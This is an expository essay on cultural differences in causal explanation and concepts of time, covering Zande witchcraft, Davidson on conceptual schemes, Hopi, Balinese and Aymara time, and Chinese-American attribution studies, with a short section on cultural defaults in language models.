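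Robin Horton, an anthropologist whom Legare and colleagues quote, saw religious and scientific thought as attempts to explain and influence everyday events. Evans-Pritchard's evidence mostly favours Horton. When a man has a long and serious illness, his relatives look for the witch at once, because the witch can still withdraw the harm. Hunters may look for one at the height of the season but not at the end. Nobody looks for the witch behind a snakebite after the victim has recovered. People who only wanted to express an attitude to misfortune would have no reason to time their inquiries this way. Winch's reading fits better when a loss is beyond repair, because the sufferer then usually laments, blames witchcraft in general and takes no further steps.

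Winch was also arguing against the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who doubted that anyone could describe another society's standards without using their own. MacIntyre (1964), in *Is Understanding Religion Compatible with Believing?*, argues that to have a concept is to be able to use it correctly, so two people cannot share a concept unless they share at least some judgements that involve it. This seems to be a problem for a European who denies that there are any witches. But Evans-Pritchard writes that he came to apply the idea of witchcraft as spontaneously as the Azande did. He could tell that it was relevant to Kisanga's split bowl and irrelevant to a beginner's stool. He agreed with the Azande a good deal about how to use the concept, without believing that witches existed.

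### Davidson's argument against wholly alien schemes

MacIntyre's premise leads to a stronger conclusion. If understanding someone requires shared judgements, then perhaps nobody could ever identify a culture with which they shared none. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues for a conclusion of this kind. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories through which a person or a culture organises experience. It is a more sweeping notion than a cultural frame, since people with different expectations about dinner may have all the same categories. The argument runs roughly as follows:

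1. People whose languages translate into each other share a conceptual scheme. A wholly alien scheme would therefore need a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To recognise sounds as language, we must take the speakers to have many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions.
3. We cannot attribute such beliefs to people without translating what they say.
4. We cannot translate what they say without assuming a great deal about what they believe.
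5. The only way to begin is to assume that they agree with us about most things, and to translate accordingly.
6. So we could never have good grounds for judging that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

Davidson admits that the link between translation and belief in steps 2 and 3 needs more support, so he asks whether something could count as a language by another test, such as organising experience or fitting it. Organising requires separate things to organise. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but it is unclear what it would mean to arrange the closet itself. A language that sorted experience into events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe would already be very like ours.

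Fitting does no better, because a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would then be one that was largely true but untranslatable, and Davidson replies that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. He relies on a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski. To be satisfactory, a theory of truth has to yield one statement for each sentence *s* in the language *L* that it covers. The statement has the form

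*s* is true if and only if *p*

where *p* is *s* itself, if *L* is the language of the theory, or a translation of *s* into that language. For the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss", *p* is "snow is white". Without a translation there is nothing to put in place of *p*.

Step 5 is the principle of charity. In Davidson's example, a companion watches a ketch sail past and admires the handsome "yawl". Either he has mistaken the ketch for a yawl, which is a similar sailing boat, or he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he sees well and has a clear view, the second is more likely. Evans-Pritchard faced the same choice over the man who hanged himself. He could have decided that the speaker knew nothing about the rope, but he asked more questions and concluded that "witchcraft killed him" named one cause among several.

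Davidson's principle of charity leaves room for disagreement. Evans-Pritchard and the Azande could disagree about witches only because they agreed about termites, shade and falling beams. Davidson also argues that no evidence can settle whether a difference lies in people's beliefs or in their concepts. If so, there may be no single right answer to whether the Azande have a false belief or a category that Europeans lack.

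A critic can object that the argument shows only that we could not recognise a wholly alien language, not that none exists. Davidson would answer that we can't make sense of that possibility. The objection matters little for the question of cultural frames, because nobody doubts that the Azande have a language, and Evans-Pritchard learned it. If the argument works, it rules out the most extreme version of the strong reading, in which people from two cultures share no starting point for an explanation.

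Davidson's argument does not rule out smaller differences. He asks only that we count others right in most matters, and he denies having shown that all speakers share one scheme. He says that failures of translation can be clear when they are local enough, because the successful translation around them makes them intelligible. But someone has to notice these failures first, and charity, the practice of counting others right, can make that harder. The American woman who read about the Indian wedding made sense of the groom's parents by crediting the letter writer with an assumption of her own. A visitor who took the Zande word for witchcraft to mean "bad luck" would agree with much of what people said about the granary. He would learn of his mistake only when the relatives of the dead tried to find out who was responsible.

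## Whether every culture treats time as a line

The Tiv elders disagreed with Bohannan about why Ophelia drowned and whether Gertrude should have remarried, but nobody disputed that the funeral came before the wedding. A cultural difference over the order of events would go deeper than any described so far, because every story and every causal explanation depends on some things happening before others. Popular books do claim differences this deep, for instance that the Hopi of Arizona have no concept of time.

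Such claims usually run several ideas together. Linear time is the view of time as a single ordered sequence that runs one way and does not return. People often add that it comes in equal units and that it looks like a line. That makes five separate claims:

- Events are ordered, so that some come before others.
- Time runs one way: people remember yesterday and wait for tomorrow.
- Time does not return, so this Tuesday is not last Tuesday over again.
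- Time comes in units of equal size, such as hours, that people can count.
- Time lies along an axis in space, for example from left to right.

A culture could have some of these ideas about time without the others. People who have never seen a clock can still know that the flood came before the harvest.

### Order and direction in Hopi

The idea of a people without a concept of time goes back to Benjamin Lee Whorf, a fire-prevention engineer who studied Native American languages. In *An American Indian Model of the Universe*, he wrote that a person who knows only Hopi has no general notion of time as a "smooth flowing continuum" in which everything moves at an equal rate out of a future and into a past. He also claimed that Hopi has no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to what English speakers call time.

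Benjamin Lee Whorf learned most of what he knew about Hopi from one speaker who lived in New York, and he made one short trip to the reservation. He argued partly from how the two languages count days. English speakers say "three days" just as they say "three chairs", although nobody can line up three days and look at them. Hopi speakers, he thought, say the equivalent of "on the third day" instead. In his view, they think of daylight coming back each morning rather than a new day arriving.

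The German linguist Helmut Gipper re-examined the case in *Is There a Linguistic Relativity Principle?*, using new fieldwork on the reservation. He found that Hopi does have nouns for stretches of time and ways of separating past from present. His student Ekkehart Malotki went much further in *Hopi Time* (1983), which has more than 600 pages and is based on four years of research. The book opens with a Hopi sentence in which someone wakes a girl early the next day, at the hour when people pray to the sun. Malotki describes knotted strings and notched sticks people used to keep track of days. He also lists the compound *payistala*, literally "three-times-day", for the third day of a ceremony, and argues that the verb ending *-ni* marks the future.

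In a review quoted in Northern Arizona University's *Hopi Time reviews*, the linguist Bernard Comrie called Malotki's argument "devastating". He noted that Malotki presented hundreds of Hopi sentences, while Whorf had not presented any.

Whorf's own grammar of Hopi also counts against the popular version of his claim. He held that a Hopi verb shows whether the speaker is reporting something that has happened or is happening, expecting something, or stating a general truth. Speakers who must distinguish reports from expectations treat what has happened differently from what has not happened yet.

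Whorf's defenders say he made a narrower claim. John Lucy, who studies how language affects thought, points out that Whorf put "time" in quotation marks and wrote of "what we call" time. On this reading, Hopi speakers have a concept of time, but it differs from the English one. Comrie also doubted that the suffix *-ni* is a tense, because it has many other uses, such as commands and wishes. Hopi may then have no tenses, but speakers of a tenseless language can still place events in time with words like "yesterday".

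The linguist Leanne Hinton objected to Malotki's translations. He translated a Hopi expression for three repetitions as "three times", and the English word "times" made the sentence look as if it were about time. Davidson's principle of charity carries the same risk of reading the interpreter's concepts into the speaker's words. Hinton's objection weakens some of Malotki's examples, but a story about what someone did the next morning still puts events in order, even if a few of the translations are loose.

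### Dates that come round again in Bali

In *Person, Time, and Conduct in Bali*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1966) described a Balinese calendar in which several weeks of different lengths run at once. The most important weeks have five, six and seven days. Every day has a name in each of these weeks, and the combination of names determines what the day is good for.

If the days are numbered from any starting point, the place of day *n* in each week is the remainder after dividing *n* by 5, by 6 and by 7. Two days have the same three names only if the number of days between them is a multiple of all three, and the smallest such number is 5 × 6 × 7 = 210. Many temples hold their festival each time their own combination recurs.

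A date of this kind identifies a day within the 210-day round but not which round. If a visitor asks when a house burned down and gets only the day's three names, the fire may have happened 30, 240 or 450 days ago. Geertz said that the Balinese use the calendar to find out what kind of time it is, rather than what time it is. He concluded that they experience time as a series of separate present moments that lead nowhere.

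In *The Past and the Present in the Present*, Maurice Bloch (1977) objected that Geertz had relied on evidence from ritual. He argued that the Balinese reason about sequence and duration as everyone else does when they deal with farming and village politics. He also argued, much as Davidson did, that if other people really had a different concept of time, anthropologists could not communicate with them, which they plainly can.

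Bloch separated ritual from practical life too sharply, since the Balinese also use a three-day week to decide when markets meet. But a recurring date does not imply that time itself returns. People celebrate Christmas every year without thinking it is the same Christmas. The anthropologist Leo Howe (1981) argued similarly that Bali's cycles repeat but each round still follows the one before. Hopi speakers could likewise regard each morning as the same daylight returning, as Whorf described, and still know that time had passed since they last saw it.

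### Units, and where the counting starts

Cultures differ much more in whether they divide time into equal units. *When time is not space* (Sinha, Da Silva Sinha and colleagues, 2011; online 2014) reports that Amondawa, the language of a small community in the Brazilian Amazon, has no calendar based on numbers. Its speakers name parts of the day and the year after the sun, the rain and what people do then. They do not count their age in years, but take new names as they pass from one stage of life to the next.

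Vera da Silva Sinha (2018) found much the same in three other indigenous languages of Brazil. None has a word for "time" or names for the days of the week or the months. Speakers refer to intervals by the water level, a cool breeze, birdsong or the position of the stars.

People who own clocks also measure time by events. English has "lunch time", and the Chinese expression *chá xiē* means the time it takes to drink a cup of tea. An hour requires numbers and a unit of fixed length, whereas an interval based on an event requires only that people know the event. Two people who watch the same river may be able to arrange to meet "when the water drops", but a visitor would not know when to come.

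Events still have an order in all these cases. Someone who says "after the rains" is putting one event before another, and life stages with different names come in a fixed sequence. When newspapers reported the Amondawa research in 2011, Chris Sinha told the BBC that the Amondawa were not a people without time and could talk about sequences of events like anyone else.

Two groups can also divide the day into the same hours but number them differently. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) gives the example of Swahili, whose speakers count the hours from sunrise, taken as 6 a.m., so 11:30 a.m. in English is 5:30 in the morning in Swahili. Someone who translates a bus's departure time word for word will arrive six hours early. Nothing in the translation would reveal the mistake, because buses also leave at 5:30 a.m.

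### Which way time points

English speakers usually talk as if the future were in front of them and the past behind. *With the Future Behind Them* (Núñez and Sweetser, 2006) describes the opposite arrangement in Aymara, a language of the Andes. The word *nayra* ("eye", "front" or "sight") also refers to the past, and *qhipa* ("back" or "behind") also refers to the future.

Words alone are weak evidence, because they may be old figures of speech that nobody pictures any more. Núñez and Sweetser therefore looked at gestures. Miller's *Language and Time* (2006) reports that they had 20 hours of video of conversations with 30 Aymara volunteers. According to a newspaper report, *Indians see past, future in reverse, study says* (2006), speakers waved over their shoulders when they mentioned the future and swept their hands forward for the past, keeping close to the body for recent events and reaching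 further for distant ones. Elderly people who had not mastered Spanish did this most clearly. The linguist David McNeill told Miller that the Aymara seem to link time with sources of knowledge. People know what has already happened, just as they can see what is in front of them.

Some English phrases put earlier events in front. Soup that comes ahead of the fish comes earlier, but "ahead" here means nearer the front of the sequence, whichever way the diners are facing. Núñez and Sweetser distinguish such phrases from those that put the past in front of the speaker, and only the latter are unusual.

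Aymara and English speakers would put the same events in the same order. They differ only in which way the speaker faces, which is toward the past in Aymara and toward the future in English. An English reader who saw the Aymara phrase for "last year", *nayra mara*, translated literally as "front year" would probably take it to mean next year, but one sentence of explanation would correct the mistake.

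People in Pormpuraaw, a remote Aboriginal community in Australia, do not use the body as a reference point at all. Boroditsky and Gaby (2010), in *Remembrances of Times East*, report that they arrange time from east to west. cogsci.nl, a cognitive science blog, explains the test, in which people laid out cards while facing different directions. The direction of the cards changed whenever the person turned:

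| Person faces | Cards run from earlier to later |
|---|---|
| South | Left to right |
| North | Right to left |
| East | Toward the body |
| West | Away from the body |

Boroditsky and Gaby relate this east-to-west layout of time to the path of the sun. Science News' *Aboriginal time runs east to west* describes the day after tomorrow as two days to the west. The sun cannot be the whole explanation, because Thaayorre people in Pormpuraaw who speak only English do not lay time out in the same way as neighbours who also speak Kuuk Thaayorre. Kuuk Thaayorre speakers do not actively use spatial metaphors for time, but they constantly use compass directions to say where things are, and they apparently carry that habit over to time.

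People in the same community can also arrange time in different ways. *Spatialization of time in Mian* (2012) describes a similar test among the Mian of Papua New Guinea. Some people arranged time from left to right or toward the body, and others from east to west or from west to east.

An experimenter who asks someone to put a set of pictures in order has more or less asked for a line, so these tests show which line people choose, but not whether they would have pictured one anyway. Majid, Gaby and Boroditsky write in *Time in terms of space* that people across cultures use space to represent time, for example in graphs. Amondawa may be an exception, at least in speech. Sinha and colleagues argue that the language has plenty of words for location and movement, but that its speakers do not use them for time.

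### The vertical line in Mandarin

In Mandarin, last month is literally the "up" month and next month the "down" month, although Mandarin speakers also use words for front and back. The most famous experiment on this subject, in Lera Boroditsky's *Does Language Shape Thought?* (2001), tested whether this affects how they think even when they are using English. Participants looked at pictures of objects arranged horizontally or vertically, then judged statements such as "March comes earlier than April". Mandarin speakers answered faster after vertical pictures and English speakers after horizontal ones, but the experiment has been hard to replicate.

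David January and Edward Kako (2007) failed in six attempts to reproduce the result for English speakers. Jenn-Yeu Chen (2007) also failed to reproduce it in four experiments that included Chinese speakers. Chen then counted expressions for time in Chinese news and found more horizontal than vertical ones, so the original claim exaggerated the difference between the languages.

Boroditsky and two colleagues (2011) returned to the question with a different test, in which participants pressed one of two keys to judge whether one picture showed an earlier or a later moment than another. When one key was above the other, Mandarin speakers were faster if the upper key meant "earlier", and English speakers showed no such preference. When the keys were side by side, both groups were faster if the left key meant "earlier". This supports a weaker claim, that Mandarin speakers can arrange time vertically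 as well as horizontally. It does not show that the words are responsible, since centuries of writing Chinese from top to bottom could also explain the result.

There is no good evidence of a people whose idea of time lacks order or direction. Cultures differ somewhat in whether they emphasise what recurs or what is new, but nobody has shown that any group takes a recurring day to be the same day. They differ a great deal in whether they divide time into equal units and in how they map it onto space. People who agree on all five points may still disagree about whether a present trend will continue, but that is a difference in expectation, not in how they understand the structure of time. A model is therefore much more likely to misunderstand someone about an hour or a date than about whether time runs forward.

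### How programs and models divide the day

The Twitter greetings study *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter* and Shwartz's work on words such as "morning" both date from before chatbots were common. Shwartz later applied her best method to 27 languages.

In an interview with UBC Language Sciences, Shwartz compared the hour at which her respondents said night begins with the average sunset in their country's capital in October, when she ran the survey:

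| Country | Sunset | Night begins |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6:30 p.m. | 6:59 p.m. |
| Italy | 6:30 p.m. | 6:22 p.m. |
| India | 5:52 p.m. | 4:49 p.m. |

In the United States and Italy, night begins within half an hour of sunset. In India it begins an hour before sunset, so even the meaning of "night" does not depend only on the sun. Shwartz warns that the survey was small and that she ran it only once. She posted it during her own working hours, so people who answered at two in the morning in another country may not have had typical ideas about when night starts. Some respondents used "midnight" for the whole period until sunrise, which surprised her because she takes it to mean exactly 12 a.m.

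Today's models have defaults of this kind, and they are not always American. In a conversation from *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), a user chats about a building and then asks Qwen-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, what time it is on the clock. With no hint about the user's culture, the model answered "morning". It gave the same answer when the user was called Wei Zhang and mentioned table tennis, but answered "afternoon" when the user was called Michael and mentioned basketball. The researchers conclude that the model's default is closer to China.

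This is a single example, and neither answer was good. A user's nationality doesn't affect what a clock shows. The model reacted to the cultural hints, but it had no information about the clock and should have stated that.

Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, tested something closer to order and direction. They gave four models passages about dated events, told them what year it was "now", and asked them to rate from 0 to 1 how close an event was to the present. They replaced names of people and events with placeholders so the models could not rely on memorized history. Across 19,448 date-event pairs, ratings were highest at the present and fell in both directions, more steeply toward the future. Beyond 50 years, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini became erratic.

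These models can place events before and after a moving "now". But a model can do much of this by subtracting one year from another, and the dates in a passage already divide time into equal units. Zhang and Rayz did not compare cultures.

### Metaphors for time from a Gemini model

In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) compared cultures through metaphors generated by Google's Gemini 3 Flash (preview version). They asked the model to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." with a culturally grounded metaphor and to avoid tourist clichés. The sentences covered five concepts: time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt named the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or named no culture, a condition meant to show the model's cultural default. They collected 20 answers for each combination of concept and condition, for a total of 600 metaphors, all in English.

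To compare the metaphors, they used a second Google model that turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. If each list is an arrow in space, the cosine distance between arrows *u* and *v* depends only on the angle between them:

distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and the bars mean an arrow's length. The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 for arrows at right angles and 2 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

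Chang and colleagues averaged the 20 embeddings in each condition to get its centre. For each concept, they then checked whether the default centre was nearer to the American centre than to, say, the Indian one. Since any two samples will differ a little by chance, they used a randomisation test, though they do not say what they shuffled.

The numbers below are invented. Each metaphor has two coordinates instead of 3,072, and each country has three metaphors instead of 20. The default centre is at (1, 0).

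| Invented metaphor | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| US 1 | (1, 0) |
| US 2 | (0.96, 0.28) |
| US 3 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| India 1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| India 2 | (0.28, 0.96) |
| India 3 | (0, 1) |

1. Average each group. The American centre is about (0.85, 0.36) and the Indian centre about (0.36, 0.85).
2. Measure the distance from the default. It is 0.08 for the American centre and 0.61 for the Indian one, a gap of 0.53.
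3. Suppose that the country labels make no difference. Then any three of the six metaphors could have been the American ones. There are 20 ways to choose three out of six.
4. Work out the gap for all 20. Only one other choice gives a gap as large, namely the one that swaps US 3 with India 1, for which the gap is 0.65.
5. Two choices out of 20 therefore give a gap of at least 0.53, so *p* = 2/20 = 0.10.

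This result is not significant by the usual standard, which requires *p* to be below 0.05, although 0.08 and 0.61 look very different. With only three metaphors per country, *p* could never fall below 1/20, or 0.05. With 20 per country, there are about 138 billion ways to assign the labels, so researchers normally try a random sample of them.

In the real data for time, the default centre was significantly closer to the American centre than to the Indian (*p* < 0.01) or Brazilian one (*p* < 0.001). Its distance from the American centre did not differ significantly from its distance from the Japanese or Chinese one. For death, the default was closer to the United States than to China, India or Brazil. The results for the other concepts were mixed. For freedom, the default was closer to the United States than to India, and closer still to Brazil. For success, it was closer to Japan than to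 the United States, and for family there were no significant differences.

Six of the 20 comparisons favoured the United States, two favoured another country and 12 were not significant. Chang and colleagues describe no correction for running so many tests, and one in 20 should fall below 0.05 by chance. A strict correction would divide 0.05 by 20 and require *p* to be below 0.0025. The result for time in Brazil meets that threshold, but the one for India may not, since its *p* lies somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01.

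They also measured how much the 20 metaphors in each group varied. Naming a culture sometimes made the answers less varied. For death in India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky. For death in China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Both images come from real traditions, but a writer who asked for several ideas would keep getting the same one.

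Chang and colleagues' measurements do not establish their conclusion that the model often acts as a translator, putting local expressions on a dominant way of thinking. The Indian and Brazilian metaphors for time were further from the default than the American ones, so naming the country changed what the model wrote. But an embedding cannot show whether the idea changed or only the vocabulary. If the model mentions the Ganges when someone asks for an Indian metaphor, the sentence may move away from the default even if it still compares time to a river.

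The embedding model may also have its own cultural default. If it learned mostly from American text, it might place American images close to sentences with no cultural content. A second embedding model from another company would be an easy check, and human readers from the five countries would be a better one. Chang and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation, the use of a single model and the use of only English among their limitations. Metaphors in Hindi or Portuguese might have differed in ways that disappear in English.

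More answers from the same model would not solve these problems. The 20 metaphors for India show what Gemini writes about India, and nobody compared them with metaphors that Indians use. Chang and colleagues also do not report which images the model chose for time. A river or a road would fit linear time, but a wheel would not. To show whether the model treats time as a line, someone would have to sort the 120 metaphors for time by what they imply about order, direction and return.

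## How Chinese and American participants judge causes and predict change

Two people can agree on the order of events and still disagree about what caused the last one or what will happen next. Evans-Pritchard found a disagreement about causes by living among the Azande. Since the 1990s, psychologists have looked for smaller differences by giving the same tasks to students in China and the United States, and researchers now also give some of these tasks to language models. The best-known experiments study causal attribution (deciding what caused an event) and the expectation of change (whether a person expects a present state or trend to continue, stop or reverse).

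### Fish, footballs and murders

People often attribute a person's actions to character and overlook circumstances. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error. *Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) proposed that the bias comes from a learned theory of social behaviour. Morris and Peng expected this theory to be more widespread in individualist cultures like the United States than in collectivist ones like China, where people give more weight to the group.

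In the first study, American and Chinese students judged what caused the movements in short cartoons. In one kind of scene, a group of fish advances on a single fish, which shoots forward. It may be swimming ahead of its own accord, or the others may be driving it. Chinese students were more likely to explain its movement by something outside the fish, and Americans by something inside it. The two groups did not differ on other scenes, in which an object struck a soccer ball and the ball moved. This rules out the simpler explanation that Chinese students preferred outside causes in general or used the rating scale differently, because they should then have explained the ball's movement differently too.

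The second study compared newspaper reports of the same murders. English-language papers put more weight on the murderer's character, while Chinese-language papers put more on his situation. Morris, Menon and Ames (2001), in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency*, cite an American report that a murderer had "a short fuse" and a Chinese report about his isolation from his community.

Newspaper reports like these don't show how readers think, so the third study surveyed people directly. Respondents weighed personal and situational causes of recent murders and judged whether a change in the situation would have prevented them. Chinese and American answers differed on both questions. The second question helps check the first, because someone who really blames a murderer's character should doubt that different circumstances would have stopped him.

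A murderer can be both quick-tempered and isolated, just as termites and witchcraft can both explain why a granary fell. Chinese and American participants may therefore agree on the facts of a murder and differ only in which cause they think is worth mentioning. An American who reads only about the murderer's isolation could easily think the reporter was making excuses for him.

### Predicting the next point on a graph

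*Culture, Change, and Prediction* (Ji, Nisbett and Su, 2001) reports five studies with students at the University of Michigan and Beijing University. In the first, 56 Americans and 63 Chinese read four stories and estimated how likely a change was in each. The characters had Chinese names in the Chinese students' version and English names in the Americans' version.

| Possible change | Chinese estimate | American estimate |
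|---|---|---|
| A couple who have dated for two years break up after graduation | 60% | 40% |
| Two kindergarten children who are fighting become lovers one day | 66% | 53% |
| A student from a poor family becomes rich | 43% | 22% |
| A school chess champion loses to his strongest opponent | 53% | 29% |

The size of such a difference is usually given as *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group. It follows from the test statistic that Ji and colleagues report (*F* = 75.34) and the numbers of students:

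*d* = √(75.34 × (1/56 + 1/63)) ≈ 1.6

Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large. If the answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese student would expect more change than a randomly chosen American about 87 percent of the time.

This first study has two weaknesses. A couple's chance of splitting up after graduation depends on what happens to graduates in their country, so the students may have been reporting local facts rather than a general expectation about change. Every question also asked for the probability of a change, so students who tend to give higher numbers would seem to expect more change.

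The second study avoids both problems fairly well. Another 48 American and 63 Chinese students saw 12 graphs, many about worldwide trends, with three points on each. One graph gave the growth rate of the global economy as 3.2 percent in 1995, 2.8 percent in 1997 and 2.0 percent in 1999. Students had to divide 100 percent between the rate going up, going down and staying the same, so nobody could score higher on change just by giving higher numbers overall.

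Growth fell by 0.4 points between the first two dates and by 0.8 between the next two, so the fall was speeding up. The Americans thought a further fall was more likely than the Chinese did, and the Chinese thought a rise was more likely than the Americans did. This difference was significant on all 12 graphs. It was larger when a trend was speeding up, as here (*d* is about 1.3 by the same calculation), than when it was slowing down (about 1.0). Ji and colleagues had predicted this because they expected Americans to see a faster fall as a stronger sign that it would continue, and Chinese students to see it as a sign that it would soon slow or reverse.

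In the third study, 75 Americans and 58 Chinese marked the next two points themselves. For the growth graph, their answers might have looked like this:

| Forecast | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth keeps falling by 0.8 points each time | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Growth keeps falling, but more slowly | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Growth levels off, then recovers | 1.9% | 2.5% |

The figures in the table are illustrations, not data. American predictions tended to follow the first pattern, continuing the line through the last two points. Chinese predictions were more likely to bend away from the line, and they differed more from the American ones at the second new point than at the first. Chinese students were also more likely to predict at least one reversal, and in both graph studies they were more confident in their predictions than the Americans.

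Three points don't determine what comes next, so neither kind of forecast is a mistake. A student might predict a rise just from knowing that economies tend to recover from slumps. But the same difference appeared for both rising and falling trends, and knowledge about economies would not explain it on a graph of cancer death rates.

The fourth study produced a much weaker result. In it, 181 Chinese and 140 American students chose from 18 lines the one that best described their happiness over a lifetime. Chinese students were slightly more likely to choose lines that bent or reversed. For instance, 22.1 percent of them chose one U-shaped curve, compared with 12.1 percent of the Americans. Neither group was more optimistic than the other.

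The fifth study bears most directly on misunderstanding. Participants read five stories and judged why a speaker had made a remark. In one, Sharon wins $10,000 in a lottery, and her classmate Mike says that it could be a bad thing for her. Across the five stories, Chinese students rated it more likely than Americans did that the speaker was wise, and Americans rated it more likely that he was jealous or envious. The paper opens with a Chinese tale about a farmer who answers his neighbours in the same way every time his luck changes. A listener who knows the tale has a schema for Mike's remark, while one who doesn't can still make sense of it by supposing that Mike is jealous, just as the American reader of the wedding letter made sense of the groom's parents.

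### From causes to trends

Ji and colleagues suggest how the two lines of research might be connected. They write that Western linear thinking may go with a belief that causes and effects match one to one, so that events form a chain. Someone who thinks this way about the economy will look for the one thing that is reducing growth and expect growth to fall for as long as that cause lasts. Someone who believes that many things affect growth will expect some of them to raise it again.

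They also link expecting change to how people judge others. If circumstances keep changing people, a criminal will not always be a criminal, and his character explains less of what he did.

The five studies do not test these links, because nobody asked the students what was making growth fall. The first link is also not logically necessary, since a person could believe that every effect has exactly one cause and still predict that a trend will turn. For example, gravity alone makes a ball thrown into the air slow down, stop and fall back.

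Expecting a trend to reverse is also different from believing that time is circular. On her research page at Queen's University in Canada, Ji describes the Chinese view as a "non-linear or cyclical theory of change". In such a cycle, conditions return to an earlier state while time moves forward. A student who predicts that growth will return to its 1995 level of 3.2 percent in 2003 does not expect the year 1995 to return. Both groups marked their forecasts on the same graphs, with time running in one direction along the bottom.

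### Analytic and holistic style

In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) built these results into a much wider theory of two styles of thought, analytic and holistic. In the analytic style, a person separates an object from its surroundings, assigns it to a category and explains what it does by rules about that category. In the holistic style, a person attends to the whole situation and explains events by the relations between the object and its surroundings. In their account, holistic thinkers also trust experience more than abstract logic, expect change and look for a middle way between opposing claims.

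Nisbett and colleagues think these styles of thinking come from how people live. People whose lives depend on many social roles have to watch those around them, so they get used to attending to the whole scene. What they attend to shapes what they see as a cause, which in turn shapes what they think is worth knowing and which mental habits they practise. Nisbett and colleagues trace the difference to ancient China, where farmers had to cooperate, and ancient Greece, where herding, fishing and trade left people more independent. They call this historical part speculative.

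The evidence covers attention as well as explanation. When Japanese and American participants described an animated underwater scene, the two groups mentioned the main fish equally often, but the Japanese made about 70 percent more statements about the background. The Japanese were also worse at recognising a fish when it reappeared against a different background, while the Americans recognised it equally well either way.

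Another experiment used a classic test of the correspondence bias, in which participants read an essay whose writer had been assigned a side, then judged what the writer really believed. Some participants first had to write such an essay themselves. Doing so made Korean participants much more cautious about inferring the writer's beliefs but had no effect on the Americans.

The holistic style also has drawbacks. Koreans and Americans read about a kind, religious student who was late to give a sermon when he came across a man asking for help. Among participants who did not know what the student did, both groups put the chance that he would stop at about 80 percent. Others learned that he had not stopped and were asked what chance they would have given beforehand. Americans still said about 80 percent, but Koreans said about 50 percent and were not very surprised. Nisbett and colleagues think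 that people who consider many possible causes can explain almost any outcome afterwards, and so fail to notice that they would not have expected it.

Nisbett and colleagues claim that the differences are very large, with effect sizes "often well in excess of 1.00". The first two studies by Ji and colleagues found differences that large, but the one on lifetime happiness did not. Nisbett and colleagues do not say that either group lacks the other's abilities. They compare cultures to handymen who own the same tools but reach for different ones first. Korean and American students did equally well on logic problems with abstract content, and differed only when logic conflicted with what they believed. This fits the weak reading of the argument about hidden assumptions, since people with the same abilities can learn when others would use each one.

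### A general habit or knowledge about particular things

Morris came to reject the idea that Chinese participants have a general style of looking to the surroundings, whatever they are explaining. The soccer ball example is evidence against it, and so is a story about a farmer who is knocked down by his cattle. In one version a single bull charges him, and in the other a whole herd does. Participants rated the same possible causes in both versions, including the animals' aggressiveness and provocation by the farmer. Americans put more weight on the animals' nature when one bull charged, and Chinese participants did so when a herd charged.

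Morris and colleagues conclude that Americans think of individuals as having a will of their own, while Chinese people think of groups that way. Nisbett and colleagues see attributions to groups as another sign of attention to the surroundings. Their explanation fits cases where the group surrounds a person, as when colleagues fail to integrate a difficult co-worker, but it doesn't fit the herd, because the herd is the actor in the story.

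Morris and colleagues also cite a large 1986 test by John Berry and others, in which people's scores on tasks from different domains did not correlate. The scores should correlate if each person has a general style that applies across domains.

The best evidence that cultural differences in causal explanation extend beyond social events comes from physics. According to Nisbett and colleagues, Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to mention the surroundings when they explained ambiguous events that seemed to involve water, air or magnetism. For events with more obvious causes, such as levers and colliding balls, the two groups' explanations were almost identical. The handbook chapter *Causal Cognition and Culture* notes that most research on what people believe about causes treats physical, biological and social events as separate domains. A result from one domain is therefore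 weak evidence about the others.

People seem to fall back on their cultural frame when they have little attention to spare. In one experiment, American and Hong Kong participants heard a speaker defend a political position and judged what he really thought. The two groups' judgments differed when participants had a second task to do at the same time, but not when they could concentrate. Time pressure had a similar effect in the cattle story, where it made Americans blame the single bull more and Chinese participants blame the herd more. These results favor the weak reading because they suggest that more careful thought can reduce the difference between the groups.

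Reminders of a culture may also affect how people judge causes. Researchers showed people who knew both Chinese and American culture either Chinese images, such as a dragon or the Great Wall, or American ones, such as the flag or Superman. People leaned toward explanations in terms of the group after seeing the Chinese images, and in terms of the individual after seeing the American ones. Ji reports on her Queen's University page that North Americans were more likely than Chinese participants to expect big effects to have big causes, but answered more like the Chinese participants after a prompt to think holistically.

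These experiments with reminders deserve some caution because subtle cues have not always worked when other laboratories repeated the studies. Medical Xpress (2018) describes one failed replication, in which heat-related words did not strengthen people's beliefs about climate change as they had in an earlier study.

### Two universities standing for East and West

All the participants in Ji's five studies came from two universities. The Americans were psychology students who took part for course credit, while the Chinese came from various departments and were paid, so the groups differed in more than nationality. The review *Culture and Attention* (2020) describes over 30 years of research comparing people in East Asia with people in North America. "Western" in these studies usually means American. Nisbett and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Europeans and Latin Americans may differ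 less from East Asians than North Americans do.

They reply that students should be more alike across countries than other people are, so student samples probably understate the difference. A later categorisation study, *When Age and Culture Interact* (2017), fits this, since older adults showed the expected cultural difference and younger adults did not. But it also means a result from one generation may not hold for the next.

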